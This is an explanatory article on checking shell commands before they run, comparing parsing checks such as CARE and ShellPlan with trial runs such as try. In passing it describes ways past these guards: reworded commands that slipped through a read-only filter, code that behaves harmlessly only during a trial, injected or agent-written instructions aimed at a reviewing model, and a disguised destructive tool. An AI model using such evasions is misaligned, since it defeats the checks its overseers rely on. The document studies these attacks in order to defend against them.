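# Trial Runs on a Copy and Checks by Parsing: Two Ways to Vet an Action Before It Takes Effect

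## Two ways to find out what a command will do

People who run servers or write software do much of their work by typing commands, short lines of text that copy files, install programs or delete things. Scripts store commands for later use, and AI agents (language models that operate a computer on someone's behalf) now write them too. A command normally takes effect at once, and many of its effects cannot be undone, so there is interest in software that vets a command before it takes effect. This software can work in two ways. A *parsing check* assesses a command using its text and some limited context, such as the current directory, without running it. A *trial run* executes the command on a copy of the machine's state and keeps the resulting changes separate until someone accepts or discards them.

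An *effect* is anything a command changes or reveals outside itself, such as files, processes, network messages, or records on other machines. A *policy* is the set of rules that determine which effects are permitted. Both methods are meant to compare a command's effects with a policy before those effects become real, and both have to account for the odd way a line of text turns into effects.

### From text to effects

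The *shell* is the program that interprets a command line and starts the programs named in it. On Linux the usual shell is Bash, which the GNU software project maintains. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, divides the work into seven steps. Bash reads the input, splits it into words and operators, and parses these into commands. It then performs expansions, sets up redirections (such as sending a program's output to a file), executes the command, and optionally waits for it to finish and collects its exit status, a number that reports success or failure.

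A parsing check can safely repeat the first three steps because they depend almost entirely on the text. (Aliases, abbreviations that a user has defined, are an exception.) *Expansion*, in which the shell replaces variables, wildcards and nested commands with actual values at run time, is harder to check. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, which The Open Group publishes, the shell first fills in home directories, variables, nested commands and arithmetic. It then splits the results into separate words, matches wildcards against the names of existing files, and removes the quotation marks. The value of a variable and the names of the files in a directory may appear nowhere in the command. The shell executes a nested command and puts its output where the command stood, so one program may already have run and had its effects before the shell has worked out the full wording of the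 surrounding command.

Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, built a mathematical model of the shell that also works as a usable shell. In one example, a variable holds the text `a b`. If a user lists files with the bare variable, the shell splits the value and lists two files, `a` and `b`. If the user puts the variable in double quotes, the shell looks for one file named `a b` and reports that none exists. Quoting can therefore change which files a command affects, which is especially important when the command deletes files. Greenberg and Blatt cite a script for the Steam games service that wiped people's hard drives because its programmer had misunderstood expansion.

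Shells also differ from one another. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 uses of the word "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in the parts of the standard that concern the shell, and each of these leaves room for two shells to treat the same line differently. They also found bugs in four shells in active use and in the standard itself. A parsing check therefore needs an accurate model of the particular shell that will receive the command, because a model of shells in general will sometimes be wrong.

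After expansion, the shell makes a *system call*, a request to the core of the operating system, to create a new process, and another to load the named program into it. The program receives the finished list of words and interprets them by its own rules, which are not built into the shell. It then makes its own system calls to open, write or remove files and to contact other machines. Most effects happen at this stage, after the shell has translated the typed text into words and the program has interpreted those words.

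### One deletion, checked both ways

Suppose that a user wants to clear out temporary files. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, a paper about a trial-run tool named try, give this command as an example:

`find . -name '*tmp*' -delete`

A parsing check would begin with the quotation marks. They stop the shell from expanding the asterisks, so `find` receives the pattern unchanged. Without them, the shell would first match the pattern against files in the current directory. If it found a single match there, say `tmp.log`, `find` would search every subdirectory for files with exactly that name and miss any others that match the pattern.

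The check then has to interpret the words as `find` would. The dot stands for the current directory, which `find` searches along with everything beneath it. The remaining words form an expression that `find` evaluates in order for each file, deleting the file if its name passes the test. GNU warns in the manual that if `-delete` comes first, `find` will try to delete everything below the starting point. A check that only looks for certain words would treat both orders alike. According to the manual, `-delete` also makes `find` process a directory's contents before the directory itself, and it cannot remove a directory that is not empty.

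With all that in its model, a parsing check can conclude that the command removes every file below the current directory whose name contains "tmp", plus every directory with such a name that is empty when `find` reaches it. This conclusion is precise, but it doesn't include any file names. In a programmer's project folder, the pattern probably matches scratch files. In `/var/log`, it may also match `wtmp`, the file in which many Unix systems record who logged in.

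For the trial run, the user puts `try -n` in front of the command. The tool runs the real `find` and gives it a view of the real files through an *overlay*, a file-system layer that records changes separately and leaves the files beneath untouched. `find` makes one system call for each file it deletes, and the overlay records the deletions. In Lamprou and colleagues' example, the result lists only `./tmp_build/` and `./tmp.log`, both marked as deleted. The tool then discards the changes. The user now has the actual names and can also infer that `tmp_build` must have been empty or have held only things that matched the pattern, because otherwise `find` would have failed to remove it.

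The drawback is that `find` had to run. This matters little for a program as familiar as `find`, but with an installer from an unknown website, running it is exactly what the user was nervous about.

GNU also recommends a homemade alternative, which is to run the command with `-print` in place of `-delete`, check the list, and then do the deletion. The list shows what matches, which can differ from what would be deleted. For example, it would include a directory that `-delete` would fail to remove because it isn't empty. The method also works only because `find` has a harmless action to substitute for the harmful one, which most programs lack.

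Trial runs and ordinary sandboxes both depend on *isolation*, meaning limits, enforced by the operating system or hardware, on what running code can read, write or contact. In an ordinary sandbox, such as a container with its own set of files, changes are never meant to reach the real system, and the owner can discard the environment afterwards. A trial run works out its changes against the real state so that someone can *commit* them, that is, apply them to the real system. Lamprou and colleagues coined the word "semisolate" for letting a command read the user's actual files while its writes go elsewhere. This separation is deliberately weaker than a container's. With *rollback*, unlike a trial run, the real system changes first and somebody restores an earlier state later.

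### Wrong verdicts and stale ones

A check can make two kinds of error. A *false allow* permits a command whose effects the policy forbids, and a *false block* stops one whose effects the policy permits. If the policy lets a user delete only scratch files, a parsing check that allows the `find` command as routine cleaning produces a false allow in the `/var/log` case. A check that stops every command containing `-delete` produces a false block in the project folder, presumably several times a day.

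The trial run does better here because the names are on the list. But it also has false allows, because no one can judge an effect that the tool failed to capture. By default, try collects changes to files. If a program sends a private document to another machine during the trial, no one can undo that afterward. An option cuts off the network, but then a program that legitimately needs the network will fail, and its trial will show little of what it would really have done.

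Designers of parsing checks have to choose whether to err toward stopping harmless commands or allowing harmful ones. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) deals with harnesses, the software through which a language model runs commands. It proposes that a command may run without an approval request only if the check models every character exactly as every supported shell would. According to the paper, this rule leads to more approval requests for odd but harmless commands, and the paper's own harness does not yet satisfy it. The verifier in *CARE* (2026) also errs toward stopping commands. If it cannot parse a command and finds a high-risk word in it, it denies the command by default, and a denied command never reaches the shell.

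Even a strict reading of a command's text is not enough, because context can change what the command does. For example, a project's configuration can make a version-control system start a program when a programmer only asks for the project's status. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore requires several conditions to hold before it counts a status command as read-only, and some of them concern the folder and its parent folders rather than the command's wording.

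A correct verdict can also become outdated. The *check-to-use gap* is the time between checking an action and running it for real, during which the state can change. Say the user approves the list of two deletions and runs the `find` command for real a minute later. If another program has created `tmp_results` in the meantime, `find` deletes that too. GNU's *Deleting Files* describes a much shorter gap, between `find` coming across a file and a separate program deleting it. Someone who can alter the directories during that gap may be able to redirect the deletion to a file elsewhere that they had no right to delete themselves. The `-delete` action guards against this by removing each file from within the directory that holds it.

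Committing the captured changes avoids the second run, so `tmp_results` would survive. But if a colleague has saved something important into `tmp.log` since the trial, a commit that doesn't check whether the file has changed will still delete the new version, based on a decision about the old one.

Lamprou and colleagues say that `try` is for everyday mistakes and accidents, and that malicious code written to evade it is out of scope. One of their examples is a cleanup script from a language model. If the script is started from certain locations, an expansion in it yields an unexpected path, and it deletes everything the user has permission to write. In a trial run, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` on the list of deletions and declines the changes. Looking at the effects is enough here because nobody designed the script to fool a check.

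An adversary designs attacks to get past the check. They can fool a parsing check with a command that looks like one thing and expands into another; *CARE* tries to undo such disguises before checking the command. They can also defeat a trial run by writing code that detects the copy and stays harmless until the real execution, or code that does its damage during the trial through a channel the overlay doesn't cover. A tool's record against accidents is therefore poor evidence of how well it stops attacks. A trial run of hostile code needs layers of isolation well beyond an overlay.

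### What no parser can decide, and what one run leaves out

Computer scientists would call the parsing check *static analysis* (reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it) and the trial run *dynamic analysis* (observing the program as it runs). Both methods have known limits.

Rice's theorem of 1953 sets the limit on static analysis. If the answer to a question about behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no checker can answer it correctly for every program. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) illustrates the proof with a question about the value of a variable, and the same argument works for deletions. Suppose a checker could always correctly answer "will this script delete `report.txt`?" Take any program that leaves files alone, and write a script that runs it and then deletes `report.txt`. The script deletes the file if and only if the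 program finishes, so the checker could tell, for any such program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

The difficulty isn't confined to programs that run forever. Consider a script that takes three whole numbers and deletes a file if their cubes add up to 42. Could it ever delete the file? Møller and Schwartzbach use this sum as an example of how hard even a few lines of code can be to reason about. The question stood open from 1954 until 2019, when someone found an answer after more than a million hours of computing. (It is yes.)

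The theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always gives a definite answer, but it permits one that sometimes answers "maybe". Such a checker is *sound* if its definite answers are never wrong. A guard that allows a command only on a definite "safe" from a sound checker, and stops or asks a person at every "maybe", will produce no false allows, but it will produce false blocks. A checker that always answers "maybe" is sound but useless, so the engineering goal is to reduce the number of maybes.

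A parsing check cannot name the files in the `find` example because it doesn't have a list of the directory's contents, which it could fetch. Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle there, since the command is simple enough to model completely. The theorem starts to matter when the command launches a script or a build, because the line then contains little more than the name of a program that could do anything.

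Dynamic analysis has the opposite weakness. One execution follows one path through a program and shows nothing about the others. Møller and Schwartzbach give a short program full of memory errors that appear only if it runs with exactly 42 arguments. Likewise, a script that deletes old backups on the last day of the month looks harmless when run on any other day.

This objection has less force against trial runs than against software testing in general. A tester wants to know about all future runs of a program, while someone vetting a single action only needs to know about one. If they commit the changes captured in the trial, they get the results they inspected. The paths the trial didn't take become dangerous when the command runs a second time for real, with a different clock, network or set of files, or when someone treats one clean trial as permission to run the same command whenever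 they like.

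## Judging a command from its text: the CARE verifier

Yu Liu and colleagues built the verifier in *CARE* to check each command after an agent issues it and before the shell receives it. Fixed rules settle most cases in a fraction of a millisecond. A parsing check also needs some way to handle the commands it can't settle, and CARE sends some of these to a language model.

CARE gets only the command's text, the locations of the project folder and the user's home directory, and enough read-only information about files to follow symbolic links (entries that point to other files). It doesn't get the user's request, the conversation or earlier commands.

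### From text to a score

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form, which undoes many attempts to disguise it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which reworded commands could get past a check meant to allow only read-only operations. CARE strips away outer wrappers, such as a command whose only job is to start a second shell. It also tidies quotation marks, decodes some encoded text and puts simple variables back together. These steps only process text, within fixed limits, and start no program. CARE keeps the original command so that later steps can search both versions.

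A parser called bashlex then turns the standard form into a syntax tree, a data structure that records which words name programs, which are arguments, and how the parts connect. CARE uses the tree to compute four scores between 0 and 1.

The structure score depends on how the command is put together and takes the highest value that applies: 1.00 if the command feeds text straight into a program that will run it as code, 0.30 for a nested command, and 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another.

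The meaning score starts from the program's name, which CARE looks up in a list of about 250. Programs that only read files get 0, local copying gets 0.15, network transfers get 0.40, starting another shell gets 0.60, and plainly destructive operations get 1.00. A name that isn't on the list gets 0.35. Certain options and targets add to these values.

CARE's path score depends on where the command acts and whether it reads or writes there. Reading an ordinary system configuration file scores 0.10, and writing to it scores 0.70. Cloud credentials score 0.85 either way, because reading them is already harmful. Files in the project folder score 0.

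The pattern score comes from 139 rules that describe known risky commands. Liu and colleagues took 92 of them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. They wrote the other 16 themselves. CARE multiplies each rule's confidence value by a weight for its source (1.00 for ATT&CK, 0.85 for GTFOBins and 0.60 for the team's own rules) and again uses the highest result.

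The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for anything in between. In one example from the paper, an agent uses variables to assemble a command that deletes system logs. After CARE reconstructs the command, its four scores are 0.95, 1, 1 and 0.90. The combined score is 0.975, so CARE denies the command immediately.

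Liu and colleagues describe the sum as a heuristic that people can audit, and it isn't a probability of harm. No single score can cause an outright denial, because it can contribute at most 0.30. A program that isn't on the list contributes only 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so CARE allows a command that starts an unfamiliar program unless something else about the command raises the sum.

### A file transfer in the uncertain band

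The paper's example of an uncertain case is a developer's command that copies a folder of finished software to another machine:

`rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`

The program `rsync` belongs to the network class, so the meaning score is 0.40. The paths raise no concern and the structure is plain, but a rule about transfers between machines matches and gives a pattern score of 0.75:

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345

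That is a warning, and very nearly a denial. CARE can then turn a warning into a denial without using a language model if the command matches a rule from a public catalogue with a score of at least 0.80, if it is a high-risk kind of command with a meaning score of at least 0.70, or if it writes to a protected location or accesses any secrets. The transfer meets none of these conditions, so CARE sends the case to Qwen3-Coder-30B, a language model from Alibaba.

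The model receives the command, its score, and the names of the checks and rules the command triggered. The prompt tells the model to answer "dangerous" unless it is confident the command is routine and reversible. Here it answered "safe", and `rsync` copied 42 files.

The verdict was right, but the model had little to base it on. Nothing in its input showed whether the user had asked for the transfer, whether `gpu01` belonged to the user's employer, or whether someone had left a password in the build folder. If a malicious web page had led the agent to attempt the same transfer, the model would have received identical input and presumably given the same verdict.

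### Results on labelled commands

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Nearly all the dangerous ones came from two public collections of attack tests. Most of the safe ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of Bash commands with English descriptions. They tuned the weights and thresholds on separate commands and kept variants of the same template in the same set, so that the test wouldn't contain near copies of the tuning data.

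The published percentages work out to 167 dangerous commands blocked and 53 allowed, with 3 safe commands blocked by mistake. Two ratios summarise this. *Precision* is the share of blocked commands that really were dangerous, here 167 out of 170, or 98%. *Recall* is the share of dangerous commands that the check blocked, here 167 out of 220, or 76%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

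F1 = 2 × 167 / (2 × 167 + 3 + 53) = 85.64%

CARE stopped 76% of the dangerous commands. Its F1 score is higher, at 85.64%, because F1 also accounts for false blocks, and CARE made very few.

The table compares CARE with some of the alternatives that the researchers ran on the same commands.

| Check | F1 | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
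| 22 text patterns | 29.46% | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (rules) | 72.62% | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 73.09% | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety model) | 65.58% | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

Some of the competing methods were at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues rebuilt OpenClaw4Layer from a published design, and Granite Guardian is a general content-safety model that wasn't made for shell commands. The fairest comparison is probably with the language model that judged every command, since CARE uses the same model for its uncertain cases. CARE did much better and called the model far less often.

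The language model had little effect in this test. CARE gave 117 warnings, and its three tests turned 94 of them into denials. The model reviewed the other 23. It denied 20 and allowed 3, which were all harmless `rsync` transfers. Those three commands account for the whole difference between the last two rows, which Liu and colleagues report is not statistically significant. With the model switched on, most commands still took about 0.25 ms, but the slowest 1% took 50 ms or more.

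The lower threshold matters more than the model. When the researchers lowered it from 0.15 to 0.10, the version without the model blocked 97% of the dangerous commands but also 23% of the safe ones. So 46 dangerous and 70 safe commands scored between the two values. Many of these probably used programs missing from CARE's list, which score 0.105 on their name alone. CARE can't tell whether an unknown program is harmless, whatever the threshold.

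Another caution is that 40% of the test commands were dangerous, while the share in ordinary use should be far smaller. Liu and colleagues work through a case with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous ones and miss 24, and it would also stop about 90 harmless commands. More than half of its denials would then be mistakes, even with a false-positive rate of 0.91%.

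Performance also fell on unfamiliar material. CARE's F1 was 68.91% on GTFOBins commands involving programs that the rule-writers had set aside. On published exploit code it was 66.33%, well below the 81.52% for simple text patterns, which did better because exploit code tends to reuse the same destructive phrases. CARE held up better on deliberately disguised commands, with an F1 of 88.62%. Its false-positive rate across these three collections ranged from 8% to 13%, roughly ten times the headline figure.

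The check seems to interfere very little with everyday work. The researchers gave an agent 300 ordinary shell tasks, with up to five turns each. The agent completed 65.33% of them both with CARE and with no guard, and CARE issued only four denials.

### What the container test measured

Blocking a command prevents harm only if the command would have worked, so Liu and colleagues also ran attacks. They gave Qwen3-Coder prompts with harmful aims and collected 600 commands it wrote in response. They ran each command for up to 30 seconds in a container without access to outside networks. They counted a command as *realised harm* if the guard allowed it and it then ran successfully.

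With no guard, 449 of the 600 commands (74.83%) ran successfully. CARE without its language model cut this to 224 (37.33%), about half as many. This success rate describes a particular set of attack commands and doesn't estimate how often an agent would cause damage in practice. It also doesn't measure the amount of damage, since a command that ran cleanly and did almost nothing counts the same as one that wiped the container. Liu and colleagues treat the rate only as a way to compare guards.

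The full version of CARE did considerably worse, at 52.50%. Its language model released 91 successful attack commands that the fixed rules would have stopped. The same model had written the attacks, which the researchers suggest may be why it misjudged them, but they haven't tested this with a different judge. For an agent likely to face hostile input, they recommend the version without the model.

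Granite Guardian had a lower rate of realised harm, 26.33%, because it blocked 72% of the attack commands. But it also blocked more than half of the safe commands in the three additional collections, so few people would keep it switched on.

### A stricter parser in everyday use

LM Studio, which makes software for running language models, added a related check to its agent Bionic in August 2026. LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* (2026) describes a parser called the Shell Judge, a language model called the Shell Reviewer, and a human who decides the remaining cases.

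The Shell Judge parses the command, lists everything the command could do in the worst case, and approves it only if every item matches a rule for a known safe use. It doesn't use a risk score. It won't approve a command containing a construct that the parser doesn't recognise, whereas CARE would let an unfamiliar program through with a risk score of 0.105. Anything the Shell Judge doesn't approve goes to the Reviewer.

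This approach requires close attention to variables. The command `git diff $base` normally displays the differences between versions of a project, but if `base` contains an option that names an output file, Git will write to that file. The Shell Judge therefore works out what `base` could contain. If the value came from `git merge-base`, a rule establishes that it is a commit hash (the identifier of a saved version), and the command can pass. The Shell Judge also accounts for an empty value, in case `git merge-base` fails. If it can't narrow down the possible values, it doesn't approve the command.

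LM Studio says the Shell Judge can approve up to 82% of the commands that one developer's agent runs, though it calls this figure anecdotal. The figure shows that the parser saves work, but readers can't tell how safe it is because the company doesn't report how often it wrongly approves a command.

Unlike CARE's model, the Shell Reviewer receives the conversation between the user and the agent. It assesses how risky a command is, whether the user authorised it, and whether it contains an obvious error. A low-risk command runs unless the user has forbidden it, a high-risk one needs evidence that the user wanted it, and the most destructive commands never run. In the `rsync` example, the Reviewer could look for the message in which the user asked for the transfer.

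An attacker could also use the conversation to influence the Reviewer. LM Studio leaves out tool output, which might contain hostile instructions, but concedes that a compromised agent could put such instructions in its own messages. The designers chose not to tell the Reviewer which ratings lead to approval, because earlier reviewers had sympathised with the agent and approved whatever it wanted.

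Other companies combine a reviewing model with a sandbox. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* runs pre-approved actions immediately, runs others in a sandbox if it can, and has a model review the rest. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the model reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a request to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

### What the text cannot show

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes an attack with a tool named `validate_patch`, which does check patches but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call looks harmless, and the output contains only the expected result. To stop this, a check would have to examine the tool's code or confine the tool while it runs, and CARE does neither. If an agent starts a script through `bash`, the meaning score of 0.60 contributes 0.18, which is enough for a warning, but the language model that receives the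 case still gets only the command line.

Some values in a command aren't set until it runs. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an upload command that is harmless or catastrophic depending on the data it sends, and text rules can't determine which. LM Studio's variable tracking helps when the possible values follow from the command itself, but not when they come from a file or a remote server that could return anything.

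Deeper analysis can recover more of this than CARE attempts to. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, a tool that analyzes a script using symbols for unknown values and follows what happens both when important steps succeed and when they fail. In the Steam script that wiped users' drives, SaSh found that a failed change of directory leaves a variable empty, so a deletion hundreds of lines later starts at the root of the file system. SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts, while ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms on the corrected versions.

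SaSh can do this because it looks for accidents. It assumes that commands mostly succeed and that people run the script under normal conditions. If it allowed for hostile input, almost any deletion could be disastrous, and it would have to warn about nearly everything. It also needs a description of what each external program does. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) proposed producing these descriptions by having a language model read the program's manual and then running the program in test environments to record its effects. The check would then depend on those earlier runs, although it runs nothing itself.

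Harm can also build up over several commands. An agent might download a file, mark it as executable and run it later, and each step might pass on its own. CARE judges each command in isolation, and Liu and colleagues place such sequences outside its scope. Yang's tool keeps a history of commands and compares it with seven known attack sequences. But Yang cleared the history between test cases, and turning this feature off changed none of the accuracy figures, so it is unknown how much the feature would catch in practice.

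Even a correct verdict applies only to CARE's own reading of a command. The shell parses and expands each allowed command again and may read it differently; *ParseGap* (2026) deals with these differences. Liu and colleagues call their check a complement "rather than a replacement for sandboxing, host hardening, or TOCTOU-safe enforcement". (TOCTOU, or "time of check to time of use", is the gap between checking something and using it.) They assume that the operating system separately enforces file permissions and isolation. They estimate that about a quarter of dangerous commands would get past CARE, leaving only those limits to contain them.

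## Running exactly what was checked: ShellPlan

CARE's verifier parses a command and, if it allows the command, passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Most checks on coding agents work this way. The shell may interpret the text differently from the verifier, so an allowed command can do something other than what the verifier approved.

*ParseGap*, a November 2026 preprint by Jieyu Li of Fudan University, describes ShellPlan, an attempt to eliminate the second reading. ShellPlan translates the command once into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then starts the programs in it directly, without passing the text to a shell.

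### How two readings come apart

A check that predicts exactly what a shell will do has to reproduce most of the shell. Greenberg and Blatt give two reasons this is hard. Expansion and execution depend on each other, because expanding a word can require running a nested command, which has its own words to expand first. The shell also makes system calls in its basic operation, so a faithful model has to include much of the operating system. The two core functions of their model take up 1,034 lines of code, and the model still relies on a parser from an existing shell, and that parser introduced a bug.

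Even a perfect copy of the shell's parser wouldn't be enough, because a check can split a line into the right words and still fail to detect that one of them tells a program to write a file. Jieyu Li compared the verdicts of eight production coding agents with what Bash did when it ran the same commands, and found that all eight approved some commands with forbidden effects.

An extra parser can also break commands when nobody is attacking. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write Bash commands for 56 small tasks, such as saving a text full of quotation marks to a file. They ran each command directly, and then again from inside a quoted string that another shell had to parse first, as can happen when a command is sent to a remote machine. With the extra parser, success fell by 55 to 73 percentage points in all eight model configurations. ShellCheck flagged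 only about a third of the commands that failed for this reason alone, because each was well formed on its own. Unlike the extra parser, a gate's parser reads the text without changing it. But the experiment shows that parsing a command correctly at one point can reveal little about what a later parser will do with it.

Some companies limit the problem by judging only simple commands in detail. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, its coding agent Codex splits a script into commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by a few basic operators. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex applies its rules to the whole script. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that rules about a command's arguments are "fragile", and that a rule forbidding a program covers only the usual way of invoking it. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that shouldn't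 depend on how a command is written.

### One reading, made into a plan

ShellPlan accepts only part of the Bash language. When a command uses a feature outside that part, or fails a check, ShellPlan *escalates* it, which means that it refers the command to a person instead of running it. Take a command that finds lines containing "TODO" in a set of text files and sorts them:

`grep -n TODO *.txt | sort`

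ShellPlan first compiles this into a plan with two commands joined by a pipe. For each command, the plan records the program's name, the words that follow it, any variables set in front of it, and any redirections. The name has to appear literally in the text, so a variable can't supply it. A nested command becomes a smaller plan inside the larger one, and the same rules apply to it.

Next, ShellPlan checks whether the policy permits `grep` and `sort` and whether it allows the `-n` option for `grep`. It also checks commands inside common wrappers, such as `timeout`, which starts another program and stops it after a set time. If any command in the plan fails these checks, none of them starts.

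If the plan passes, ShellPlan does the expansion itself and replaces `*.txt` with the names of real files. It then checks the expanded words again, because a file's name can begin with a dash and the program may treat it as an option. Claude Code avoids the same hazard by asking for approval when an unquoted wildcard appears with a program whose options can write files or run commands. ShellPlan can be less strict because it checks the actual file names. If a variable's value contains a wildcard that the shell would expand further, ShellPlan stops.

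Finally, ShellPlan starts `grep` and `sort` with `execve`, the system call that loads a program, and passes them the words it has just checked.

A refusal at this late stage can come after earlier commands in the same plan have run. Each of those commands passed its own checks, but ShellPlan has no rollback, so the agent may be left with only part of what it asked for.

### Specifications of permitted options

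Compiling the command once wasn't enough to make ShellPlan safe. Jieyu Li collected 55 commands that use only familiar inspection programs, but with arguments that make those programs write files or start other programs. An early version of ShellPlan, which compiled each command once but had no rules about options, allowed 32 of them.

The finished version has a specification for each of 20 programs, listing the options that program may receive and how many file names may follow. `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, writes its output to a second file if given one, so its specification permits only one file name. `sort` may not receive the option that names an output file. ShellPlan escalates any unlisted option, even a harmless one.

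Some arguments are themselves small programs. The text editor `sed` takes a script, and a list of options can't show what that script does. Before admitting the script, ShellPlan runs it on empty input in `sed`'s restricted mode, which rejects scripts that read or write other files or run commands. This is a small trial run inside a parsing check. ShellPlan also uses this mode when it runs the real command.

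Git needs the most work, because files inside a project can make it start other programs. Before any Git command runs, ShellPlan reads the configuration of every repository in the project folder and proceeds only if every setting is on a list of safe settings. It also forbids other commands in the same pipeline from redirecting output to a file while Git runs, since they could change the configuration after the check.

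Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan would escalate the `find` command that deletes temporary files. The person deciding whether to allow it would get no list of the files it would delete.

### Checks at the moment of opening

Suppose the policy lets an agent write inside the project folder, and the agent sends the output of a command to `out/list.txt`. A check can look up this path and confirm that it lies inside the folder. If another process then replaces `out` with a symbolic link to somewhere else, the same path leads to a different file. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to combine the check and the use in one operation so that nothing can come between them.

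ShellPlan comes close to this for redirections. It checks the path before the plan starts and again when it opens the file. To open the file, it starts from the project folder and opens `out` from there, rather than giving the operating system the whole path. It refuses to follow symbolic links and confirms that each directory is the one it checked. After that, renaming something elsewhere can't redirect it, because it already has the directory open.

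The last step is to open `list.txt`. A shell normally empties an existing file as it opens it, so opening the wrong file by mistake would erase its contents. ShellPlan instead opens the file without emptying it and checks that it is an ordinary file with only one name. A file can have several names in different folders (hard links), so a write inside the project could otherwise change a file that also belongs somewhere else. ShellPlan empties the file and writes to it only after these checks pass.

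The Linux system call `openat2` serves a similar purpose. It lets a trusted program restrict how the system follows an untrusted path when opening a file (*openat2(2)*, Linux man-pages).

Jieyu Li tested the protection with a second process that kept swapping a directory for a link to a place outside the project. In 1,000 attempts to write a file through that directory, ShellPlan never wrote outside the project, partly because 741 attempts crashed with unhandled errors when the directory vanished during a check. Only 83 attempts wrote the file where it belonged.

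These checks narrow the check-to-use gap only for files that ShellPlan opens itself. When `grep` opens a file, it uses the path it received, which may lead to a different file by then. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a design that covers more, in which the agent has no direct access to its project files and must request each read and write from a separate program, the broker. The broker works out which file a path leads to, decides whether to allow the request for that file, and compares the file's identity number again when opening it for reading. A person's approval also applies to the particular file and works only once.

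### Two theorems and what they assume

*ParseGap* contains two theorems about ShellPlan. The first is about whether what runs matches what was checked. If ShellPlan escalates a command while compiling or authorizing it, it starts none of the programs in the command and opens none of the command's output redirection files. If it admits the command, every process it starts directly is either a command from the plan that has passed the run-time checks or one of a few fixed, read-only probes, such as one that reads Git's settings. In either case, ShellPlan passes no part of the original text to a shell.

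The proof is by induction on how deeply plans nest. Apart from the probes, ShellPlan launches programs from one place in its procedure, and that place comes after the run-time checks. A command with nothing nested inside it can therefore start only as checked. A plan that contains smaller plans is always deeper than they are:

height of nested plan < height of enclosing plan

If the theorem holds for every shallower plan, it holds for the enclosing one too, and so for plans of any depth.

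This theorem covers what ShellPlan starts, but not what those programs do once they are running. The second theorem bounds their effects, provided that every command in the plan names a program with a specification. In that case, the only processes that run are the planned commands, the probes, and helpers that the user's own trusted settings call for. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files that change are approved redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and Git's index, an internal record that Git sometimes refreshes when someone checks a project's status.

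The second theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that everything outside the project folder is trustworthy, including installed programs, the user's settings and the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits. An attacker may control only the text the agent reads and the files in the project. The second is that each program behaves as its specification describes. With permitted options, it must not write other files or start other programs, and it must interpret its options as specified.

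The hardest part to establish is the assumption about programs, which no proof about ShellPlan can settle. Jieyu Li tested it by experiment. A first comparison found nine options for which ShellPlan and the real program differed on whether the next word belonged to the option. After corrections, a scan of 1,213 options found no differences. Another test tried 85 permitted Git settings with nine Git subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. These results apply only to the program versions in the test container. A later version of `grep` that adds an option or changes the meaning of an old one would need another check.

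The theorems also describe a model of ShellPlan, so they don't rule out mistakes in the actual code. Jieyu Li audited two successive earlier versions in detail, finding eight security flaws in the first and six more in the second. A third round, on the version used in the published tests, tried 21 new attacks that worked in Bash. None got a forbidden effect past the specifications, although one succeeded with a program that had no specification.

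The guarantee doesn't cover secrets, because *ParseGap* excludes reads of files outside the project. A plan can satisfy both theorems and still expose a private key to the agent.

### Test runners and interpreters

Programmers and agents usually check whether a change works by running the project's tests. On a Python project, the command may be just `pytest`. ShellPlan can parse that command correctly and start exactly the right program. But `pytest` then runs Python files from the project folder, and those files may delete things, contact other machines or start their own shell.

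No list of options can limit this, because the program exists to run project code. An attacker who controls the project's files controls that code, and an agent can rewrite the tests before running them. A checker would have to predict what arbitrary code will do, a problem to which Rice's theorem applies. The same is true of interpreters such as `python`, build tools such as `make`, and `npm`, which runs scripts that a JavaScript project defines.

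ShellPlan escalates all interpreters, but a developer can still write a policy that permits `pytest`. The first theorem still holds under such a policy, because ShellPlan runs the command it checked. The second theorem no longer applies, and ShellPlan marks the command as outside its specifications. In a test with recorded agent sessions, ShellPlan admitted 398 commands under a policy of this kind. Of these, 44 had effects that the read-only rules forbade, and all 44 were runs of `pytest`. Many of these effects were probably harmless, since `pytest` routinely leaves cache files behind, but ShellPlan could not distinguish them from harmful ones.

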